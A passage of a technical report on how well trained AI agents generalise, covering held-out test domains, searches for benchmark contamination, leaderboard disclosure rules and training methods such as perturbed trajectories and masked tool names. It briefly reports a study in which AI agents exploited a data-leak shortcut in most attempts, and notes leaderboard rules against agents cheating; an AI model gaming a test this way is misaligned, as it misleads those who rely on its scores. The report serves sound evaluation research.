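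If six training runs cost too much, the developer can use three. In each run, the developer trains the agent on three domains, validates it on one and tests it on the other two. Every domain is still held out for testing once, but the agent learns from fewer domains and may transfer less well to new ones.

All six domains come from the same developer, so an agent may also have learned that developer's style of writing schemas or simulated customers. To check this, researchers can train a final model on all six domains, using the same fixed rules, and run it once on an outside benchmark chosen at the start. They should run the untrained model on the same benchmark.

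The loss in phone support is worth investigating. The agent may be trying to operate the customer's phone itself, because it learned in the other domains that it controls every tool. But if the developer studies those failures and changes the training to prevent them, phone support becomes development data, and the developer needs a new domain to test whether the change helps more generally.

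## Checking training data and disclosing overlap

A task or environment is held out only if it is absent from the training data. Training sets are too large for anyone to read, so developers search them with software. Most of these searches compare the wording of tasks, so they can miss an environment that training and testing share.

### How developers search for test tasks

The simplest method looks for exact copies. A program cuts each test task into overlapping runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, called n-grams, and searches the training data for the same runs. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a text $x$, then a training text $x$ matches a test text $y$ when they share at least one:

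$$G_n(x) \cap G_n(y) \neq \emptyset$$

An n-gram search with a small $n$ flags common phrases, while one with a large $n$ misses copies with a few changed words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search with $n = 8$ that gives rare n-grams more weight and requires short test items to match more closely than long ones. The models' developers scanned their training data against 208 benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples for SFT.

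To find near-duplicates, a program can score how similar two texts are. Jaccard similarity, which *AdaptAgent* applied to single words, also works with n-grams. Another option is to use embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

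A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. But two requests to change a flight can get a high score even if they need different solutions, so developers often have a language model read the highest-scoring pairs and decide whether the tasks are the same.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) combines these steps in a program that uses embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test item, then has a language model judge each pair. The program detected rephrased test items more accurately than n-gram matching, which missed many of them, or embedding search alone, which produced many false positives.

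### Paraphrases that escape the search

More recent work suggests that paraphrases are common and that standard checks still miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model would learn to solve a test item even though the wording differs. For example, one test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

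The researchers searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces. They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

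To test whether such duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and about as much on the unseen half. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items made almost no difference. When only about 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

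Deleting the duplicated test items would not remove the gain, because it extends to new tasks from the same source, as it does for agents trained in a shared environment.

### An audit of 1,535 terminal tasks

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, describe one of the more thorough checks of agent training data. They generated 1,535 tasks for an agent that types commands into a terminal. They then compared each task with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, almost five million pairs in all. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, τ²-bench's airline and retail domains, and several mathematics tests.

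They used the full instruction for each training task and the problem statement or user's request for each test item. In τ²-bench, this request is the simulated customer's whole scenario. They left out reference answers, private scoring criteria and expected outcomes. The τ²-bench text also contains no tool schemas, airline or shop policy, or database records.

No pair of texts shared a run of 13 tokens, and the highest Jaccard similarity between sets of 5-grams was 0.006. The researchers also compared the texts' words and word pairs using TF-IDF, which gives rare terms more weight, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.083. A search that preserved mathematical symbols found 405 pairs that shared a run of eight tokens, but many of these runs could be common formulas.

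Zou and colleagues took the highest-scoring pairs for each benchmark, 190 in total, and had GPT-5.6 Luna read both tasks in full. They told it to flag a pair if one task was a copy or minor paraphrase of the other, or if the two were the same problem with different names. It flagged none, so they kept all 1,535 tasks.

This is good evidence that the training tasks do not copy the test tasks. The audit could have missed a paraphrase in completely different words, because every search that chose pairs for the judge relied on shared words or symbols. Like the *SCALECUA* audit, it does not count shared tools alone as contamination.

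The study contains an example of such sharing. Zou and colleagues recorded their training trajectories with Terminus-2, a program that connects a model to a terminal, and used the same program for the Terminal-Bench tests, so the agent had already practised the test's command format. Its score rose by 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 5.5 points in τ²-bench's airline domain and 2.6 in retail. Familiarity with Terminus-2 may have contributed, but it can't explain all of the agent's improvement, because the agent also gained more than 11 points on two benchmarks of office automation and everyday services that use other tools.

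### Two requests to the same airline

A text search can miss the overlap between two tasks that share an entire environment, as an invented example shows. The example uses real tool names from τ-bench's airline domain, as listed in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of similarities between agents.

- **Test request:** Your user ID is priya_nair_4410. Move reservation QK81ZD to a direct flight on 7 March.
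- **Training request:** You are priya_nair_4410 and want business class for everyone on QK81ZD, paid for with a gift card.

The only words the two requests share are the user ID, the reservation number, "on" and "a". They share no two consecutive words, so a search for shared 13-grams finds nothing and the Jaccard similarity of their 5-grams is zero. A language model would correctly classify the tasks as different, since one changes the date and the other changes the cabin.

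Yet the agent needs `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details` and `update_reservation_flights` for both the training task and the test task. It receives the same customer profile and reservation, and it has to follow the same policy. The only new tool in the test is `search_direct_flight`. A developer could generate thousands of such training tasks and truthfully report that none matched the test.

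Shared records matter because they can turn a problem into a lookup. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built a prediction task in which each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ contains the row's features and $b_e$ is a fixed amount for entity $e$ that the features do not reveal. If an entity appears in both the training data and the public test, a program can estimate $b_e$ by averaging that entity's training values. This fails on a hidden test with new entities. Seven leading AI agents wrote programs for this task, and the judges found that they had exploited the shortcut 82.5% of the time. An agent that learns a customer database during training is in a different situation, so that rate does not carry over, but a test on familiar records has the same weakness.

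### Comparing tools, rules and records

A check for shared environments has to examine more than the request. A program can extract the tool schemas and policy from each training prompt, the calls from each trajectory and the identifiers from each tool result. It then compares them with the same parts of the test environment:

- **Tool names:** How many of the test's tools appear in training under the same name, and how often did the agent call each one?
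- **Parameters:** How similar are the parameter names of each test tool to those of the closest training tool? This can catch a renamed tool. For example, `change_booking(booking_id, cabin, flights, payment_id)` and `update_reservation_flights(reservation_id, cabin, flights, payment_id)` have five distinct parameter names between them and share three, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.6.
- **Descriptions and rules:** Which tool descriptions and policy rules have close matches by embedding, and does a language model judge that they mean the same thing?
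- **Record identifiers:** Which customer, order and reservation numbers appear in both? The search should skip values such as dates and airport codes, which also occur in unrelated data.

The developer can then calculate how much of each test task is familiar. If $F_i$ is the set of functions in the correct solution to task $i$, and $F_{\text{train}}$ is the set of functions that the agent called in training, the task's coverage is

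$$c_i = \frac{|F_i \cap F_{\text{train}}|}{|F_i|}$$

In the airline example, training covers three of the four functions, so $c_i = 0.75$. Both customer identifiers match too.

A sensible first test of the check would use data with known overlap. The APIGen-MT conversations should match τ-bench on both tools and records. Simia's conversations should match on tools but on far fewer records, because its language model invented many of its records.

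*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) is the clearest published example of part of this check. It compares 145 test tasks with 1,781 training tasks built on the same public data services. No test request appears word for word in training, which the paper treats as the strongest evidence against contamination. But 135 of the 217 functions in the test solutions, or 62%, also appear in training solutions, which the paper treats as part of the design. The check therefore rules out word-for-word copying of requests but not an advantage from practice, since 127 of the 145 test tasks use at least one function that the agent has practised. Comparing its gain on those tasks with its gain on the other 18 would help to show whether the practice mattered, although a success rate from 18 tasks has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points.

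*ToolFlow* (2024), which generates tool-use conversations, compares the complete JSON text of each tool. It classifies a tool as leaked if more than 10% of its tokens fall in shared runs of over ten tokens, or if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a test tool. By these measures, its training data had no severe overlap with its tests. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of multilingual tool use, deliberately varies the overlap. The share of test examples that need an API (a callable service) that appeared in training is 17% in one split and 6% in the other.

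High similarity between training and test data does not show that the overlap raised a score. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains models to spot unsafe steps by agents, tests whether it did. Its training and test examples looked more alike when the comparison included tool descriptions. The researchers removed every SFT trajectory with a tool that scored above 0.90 in similarity to a benchmark tool, then retrained the model. Performance did not fall systematically, so those tools probably contributed little to the scores. But tools just below the threshold remained in the data and could still have helped.

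*Tev* (2026) used hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to make sure that none of its 1,170 generated training environments had the same set of files as a test task. This guards against exact copies but not near copies, because changing a single character in a file changes its hash.

None of these audits reports a search for shared policy text or for customer and order numbers. The full check is therefore still a proposal, though it needs only existing methods.

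### What leaderboards disclose

Outsiders can't run these checks without the training data, so they depend on what developers and leaderboards disclose. The leaked τ-bench demonstrations show how easily an overlap can go unnoticed. Princeton's team had used the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official code, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The team discovered the leak after spending about $1,000 on the tests, when it searched the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to analyse agent logs.

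The problem was visible in the logs because the agent's prompt contained the examples. If the agent had learned them during training, they would have been stored in its weights, and the logs might have looked normal.

Leaderboards nevertheless mostly record what happens during a test. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* announcement criticises developers for rarely sharing their prompts, settings and computing budgets. Sierra's entries link to code and experiment data, and submissions with complete trajectories can earn a "verified" mark. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires trajectories for every successful attempt, gives no credit if an agent finds the solution online, and allows submissions that involve cheating to be removed immediately. These rules help readers see how an agent solved a task, but not whether it was trained with the same tools.

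*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, recommends that leaderboards also publish exposure labels. The four labels are zero-shot, prompt-tuned on development tasks, benchmark-exposed and diagnostic-only. A model trained on τ-bench's tools could be labeled "benchmark-exposed", so readers would know not to compare it directly with a model that had never used them. The label would be more informative if it also distinguished shared tools from leaked test tasks.

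### Models with private training data

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether a label is accurate. Developers may train on thousands of private environments, and some of these could be close copies of a public benchmark.

Outside researchers could check Olmo 3's RL data for test questions because the data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues found that it contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, even though Olmo 3's developers had run a standard decontamination process. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

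Researchers can still test a private model for signs of overlap. For instance, anyone who can run the model can test it with a benchmark's tools renamed. But calculating the excess drop also requires the version from before the agent training, which companies often do not release. Searching the model's output for memorised test items cannot replace this comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues expect such searches to miss semantic duplicates, and a model can learn a tool's behaviour without memorising any task.

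A company could report how much its training data overlaps with a benchmark without releasing that data. The schemas, policies and records of benchmarks such as τ-bench are public, so the company could run the comparison itself and publish the counts. Readers would have to trust those counts, but an auditor with confidential access to the training data could verify them.

### What a report should state

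To judge overlap, a reader needs to know:

- which training stages used the benchmark's tools, rules or records, including through datasets made by other developers. Mehta and colleagues set a useful example with their disclosure about Toolathlon.
- what share of the test's tools, rules and records appeared in training, and how many calls the agent made to each tool.
- which texts the developer compared, what counted as a match and what happened to the matches.
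- whether benchmark scores influenced the choice of data, base model or checkpoint.
- how the base model scored under the same conditions.
- which versions of the benchmark, grader and agent software produced the score.

Different software versions can produce different rankings even when the models stay the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a documented correction to τ²-bench's grading that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The paper also reports that the grader had processed only about half of one agent's attempts on Princeton's leaderboard, and the rest counted as failures.

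The most important part of a disclosure can be short. For the invented airline example, it could read: "The training data use the benchmark's airline tools, policy and customer database but contain none of the test requests."

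## Training methods that reduce dependence on one environment

Audits and held-out tests can show that an agent relies on one set of tools. To reduce that reliance, a developer has to change either the data the agent imitates or where and how it practises.

### Altering recorded trajectories

Lv and colleagues traced many of their SFT agent's failures to its training data, in which every call succeeded and every tool kept its name. Their remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), alters some of the trajectories and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original data and $\mathcal{G}$ is the process that alters it, the new training set is

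$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \cup \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})$$

The researchers set $\alpha$, the altered share, to 0.3. They made three kinds of change:

- **Feedback:** A call that used to succeed now returns an unexpected message, such as the name of a replacement tool. The agent learns to make a corrected call, which then returns the original result.
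- **Fatal errors:** A necessary tool fails and has no substitute. The trajectory ends with the agent refusing to give an answer.
- **Names:** A language model replaces tool names with synonyms, adds meaningless words to them and rewrites the documentation.

The table shows the change in each agent's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy in the unchanged sandbox. The last column gives the share of impossible tasks that each agent correctly refused.

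| Training | Misleading names | Redirected tool | Reversed tools or medical setting | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| SFT, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3 |
| PAFT, 200 steps | +28.6 | +26.5 | +22.7 | 99.3 |
| SFT, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| PAFT, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback changes only, 800 steps | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
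| Fatal errors only, 800 steps | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Name changes only, 800 steps | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Some of these figures warrant caution. The SFT results for misleading names match those for the adult ticket tool, the worst of the three tools tested. The next-to-last column, labeled as the test with tools in reverse order, has the same figures for the untrained and SFT models as the medical setting.

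The large positive numbers at 200 steps are partly due to a low baseline. Plain SFT was only about 66% accurate in the unchanged sandbox at that point, compared with 82% at 800 steps. If PAFT's percentages are relative to those baselines, its accuracy with misleading names fell from about 84% at 200 steps to 79% at 800, so longer training made it slightly worse. Lv and colleagues do not report PAFT's own accuracy in the unchanged sandbox, so it is unknown whether PAFT lowers accuracy there.

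The last three rows show that each kind of change mainly fixes one failure. Only the fatal errors taught the agent to refuse impossible tasks, and feedback changes helped it most to follow a redirection. The share of altered data mattered less. At 20%, the agent refused 90.4% of impossible tasks, and at 40% it did slightly worse than at 30% on every test. The researchers suggest that too many altered examples dilute the normal ones.

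One objection is that PAFT prepares the agent for these particular tests, since its training data and the tests both include synonyms, replacement tools and fatal errors. Lv and colleagues reply that they generated the changes in the training data automatically, without knowing the specific variations in the test set. The training data are therefore unlikely to contain copied test items, but the researchers already knew how SFT agents fail and chose changes to match those failures.

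The ablation partly addresses the objection because it also tests agents on kinds of change they weren't trained on. Training on feedback changes alone reduced the loss caused by misleading names from 50.4% to 30.1%, and training on name changes alone reduced the loss caused by redirected tools from 45.3% to 34.2%. These gains were smaller than those from direct training, and refusal did not carry over at all.

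### Hiding the names

Function masking replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hammer* to train models small enough to run on a user's own device. They made the same replacements in the correct answers. They also randomised default values and added them to the parameter descriptions.

A masked version of the shop's `cancel_pending_order` might be `q7xf`, with parameters `m2` and `zk`. The agent can still tell from the descriptions that `q7xf` cancels an order and that `zk` is the reason. Memorising the names would not help, because they are arbitrary.

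Lin and colleagues considered several differences between training and testing that could cause errors. A function called `fetch_data` might read a database in training and call an outside service in the test. A parameter called `timeout` might change from a number of seconds to text such as "10s". Even a switch from `snake_case` to `CamelCase` could confuse a small model.

The training data for the Hammer models combines a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples with 7,500 examples in which no available function fits the request. The table compares the Hammer models with Salesforce's xLAM models on outside benchmarks of function calling. The scores are F1 for choosing the right function and arguments, a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect answers.

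| Benchmark | Hammer-7B | xLAM-7B | Hammer-1.5B | xLAM-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 59.9 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Seal-Tools | 91.7 | 76.9 | 88.7 | 80.4 |
| Nexus Raven | 77.4 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| **Mean** | 76.2 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 66.8 |

Hammer-7B led xLAM-7B by 8.5 points on average, mostly because of its results on Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven. The smaller Hammer model had no overall lead. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of masking, since the additional examples could have helped. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names in Seal-Tools with random strings, Hammer lost much less accuracy than a small xLAM model. This is more direct evidence that masking helps, although the test closely resembles Hammer's training.

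Even when tool names are masked, an agent could learn to recognise a tool by its description if the description never changes. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains models to use tools for visual reasoning, randomises the names and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword the descriptions.

Good tool names are still useful after training. Based on tests with coded names, *Live API-Bench* concludes that tool names should come from the vocabulary of the tool's domain. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and gives the tools names likely to be familiar to it. Human raters also generally found the new names clearer. `Figlet`, for instance, became `ascii_converter`, although `ProductComparison` became the vaguer `compare_options`. A developer could train with random names and deploy with informative ones.

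### Generating more varied environments

An agent trained with masked names still practises the same tasks under the same rules. Fu and colleagues also varied the tasks and rules by having GPT-4o invent environments for AgentRefine.

GPT-4o received a description of a person, such as their job and interests, and wrote a script to suit them. The script contained places, objects, a task and a list of permitted actions, along with irrelevant places and objects that made mistakes more likely. GPT-4o then played both roles, as in a tabletop role-playing game, choosing actions as the player and describing the results and pointing out errors as the game master. A program checked the format of the actions, and a trajectory had to contain at least two corrected mistakes before the task was complete.

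The agent sees the mistakes during training but does not imitate them. For each turn $i$, let $T_i$ be the agent's reasoning, $A_i$ its action, $I$ the instructions and $h_{<i}$ everything that happened earlier. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \mathbf{1}(A_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(T_i, A_i \mid I, h_{<i})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(A_i)$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a mistake. This matters a great deal. In an experiment with 8,000 examples, the agent completed 21.7% of the planning problems in a benchmark called PDDL. When it also imitated the mistakes, it completed 8.3%.

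Removing both the mistakes and their corrections lowered the PDDL score to 11.7% and the BabyAI score from 37.1% to 30.4%, but left the ALFWorld score almost unchanged. The corrections therefore seem to help in some new environments, even though they did not explain AgentRefine's stability when ALFWorld's commands changed. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 47 of the 50 turns marked correct and 41 of the 50 marked wrong.

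GEM, the pipeline in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, starts from existing human-written text. The researchers sampled about 250,000 passages from a web corpus and found that around 14% described a multi-step procedure. For each suitable passage, a language model lists the steps, identifies rules and dependencies, and designs tools that could carry out the steps. GLM-4.6 then writes a system prompt and a complete conversation, including the tool results, and rewrites the conversation to make it harder.

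One passage about photo editing led to a tool for adding text and a rule that the font size must be between 8 and 96 points. In the resulting conversation, the agent asks for a missing file path, rejects a font size that is too large, and tries another printer when the first one fails. An agent can learn from this conversation to check requests against written rules without training in an airline or shop environment.

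Before a conversation enters the training set, a program checks that every call matches a tool's definition. Qwen3-32B then checks that the agent did not make up any argument values. Leaving out this second check lowered the 8B model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 30.3% to 27.4%, but made little difference to the 32B model.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to turn passages directly into conversations, which costs less than running the whole pipeline. An agent trained on those conversations scored 28.4% on the same BFCL tasks. Replacing the web text with wikiHow articles gave 28.5%, so the method does not seem to depend on one source of text.

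### Choosing environments for reinforcement learning

RL environments are expensive to build, so it would help to know which ones least harm an agent's performance in other environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from two starting points. One version had only a short period of RL in WebShop, which it needed because it could hardly do those tasks at first. The other had SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each version for 150 steps of RL in a single environment and repeated every run with three random seeds.

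The table shows the results for the version with SFT. The last column is the average change across the three environments where the agent had no RL training.

| RL environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Gain there (points) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
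| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores outside the RL environment fell, whereas Xi and colleagues had found small gains on average. Liu and colleagues argue that scores fall less when the RL environment's observations contain more information and its tasks need longer plans. They estimate plan length from the number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban have both properties, while WebShop's tasks are short and ALFWorld's observations are brief.

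The realism of the training environment mattered less. An agent trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, had a 13.0% success rate in SciWorld, compared with 10.0% for an agent trained in ALFWorld, whose household tasks look more like SciWorld's experiments.

The table also fits a simpler explanation, that an agent forgets more when it learns more, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. To test this, the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to more than 65 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7, so the size of the gain does not fully explain the losses. But the agent's SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below its score after ALFWorld training, so the length of training clearly matters too. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence from four environments as indicative rather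 than conclusive.

### Adding irrelevant details

The researchers then changed the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations, leaving the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged. In a household task, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue. They added this text in half of the attempts so that the tasks did not become too hard to learn.

They tested the method with RL in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, from both starting points. Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. The best result came after RL in WebShop, when the extra text raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, compared with 21.9% before RL. Average gains in the training environments hardly changed.

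This method requires few resources, but it can weaken the test if the added text comes from the test environment. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer could add a monitor showing a WebShop page to a room in ALFWorld. An agent trained this way would have seen WebShop's text, so WebShop would no longer be a fully held-out environment.

### Reasoning before acting

Step-by-step thinking, in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, had a larger effect in some cases. After SFT and then RL in ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with thinking and 1.0% without it. Most other scores outside the training environment were also lower without thinking, though several Sokoban scores were higher.

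Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without written reasoning can learn direct links between observations and actions that work only in the environment where it learned them. Those links can be very effective in that environment. In Sokoban, the version with SFT gained 60.7 points without written reasoning and only 35.7 with it. The version without SFT gained 23.0 points without written reasoning and 36.0 with it, so written reasoning does not always reduce the score in the training environment.

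### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

SFT before RL protected some skills and weakened others. The table shows success rates before and after RL for both starting points.

| RL environment | Tested in | Covered by SFT? | Version without SFT | Version with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
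| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop data were the model's own attempts, including the failures. Seeing how an environment responds was apparently enough to make later forgetting less severe, even without good demonstrations.

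However, an environment that supplied SFT data is not held out. Only Sokoban was absent from the earlier training of the agent with SFT, and after RL that agent did worse there than the agent without SFT. Its smaller losses in the other environments show that it retained what it had learned, which is useful but doesn't show that it can handle a new environment. The same caution applies to the ranking of RL environments, since most of its tests were in environments that the SFT data covered. Liu and colleagues recommend a broad mix of SFT data when a developer doesn't know where the agent will work.

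### The cost in the original environment

General training often produces a lower score in a particular environment than training on that environment's own tasks, as the AgentRefine experiments show. Agent-FLAN's training data included ALFWorld trajectories, while AgentRefine's came from none of the environments in the table. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed and includes the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct for comparison.

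| Environment | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67.2 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| BabyAI | 25.0 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| SciWorld | 1.1 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| PDDL | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| **Mean without ALFWorld** | 8.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |

AgentRefine trailed Agent-FLAN by 22 points in ALFWorld but led by an average of 11 in the other environments. Its lead over Llama-3-8B-Instruct was smaller, and it lost to that model in BabyAI. With 70 billion weights, AgentRefine did not beat the general-purpose Llama in any of the five environments. Fu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose model's strength to its extensive additional training. Generated environments were a better source of general skill than Agent-FLAN's data, but they did not replace that broader training. Adding ordinary conversations to AgentRefine's data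 improved its results in new environments.

GEM's 8B model likewise trailed the Simia model in τ²-bench's airline domain, but not in retail. Adding irrelevant details during RL barely reduced average performance. A developer may also be able to keep most of the benefit of specialised data by altering only part of it, as PAFT does, but this needs testing in the unchanged environment.

A developer who chose between Agent-FLAN's and AgentRefine's data by ALFWorld score would pick Agent-FLAN's, but the resulting agent would complete about 1% of SciWorld tasks.
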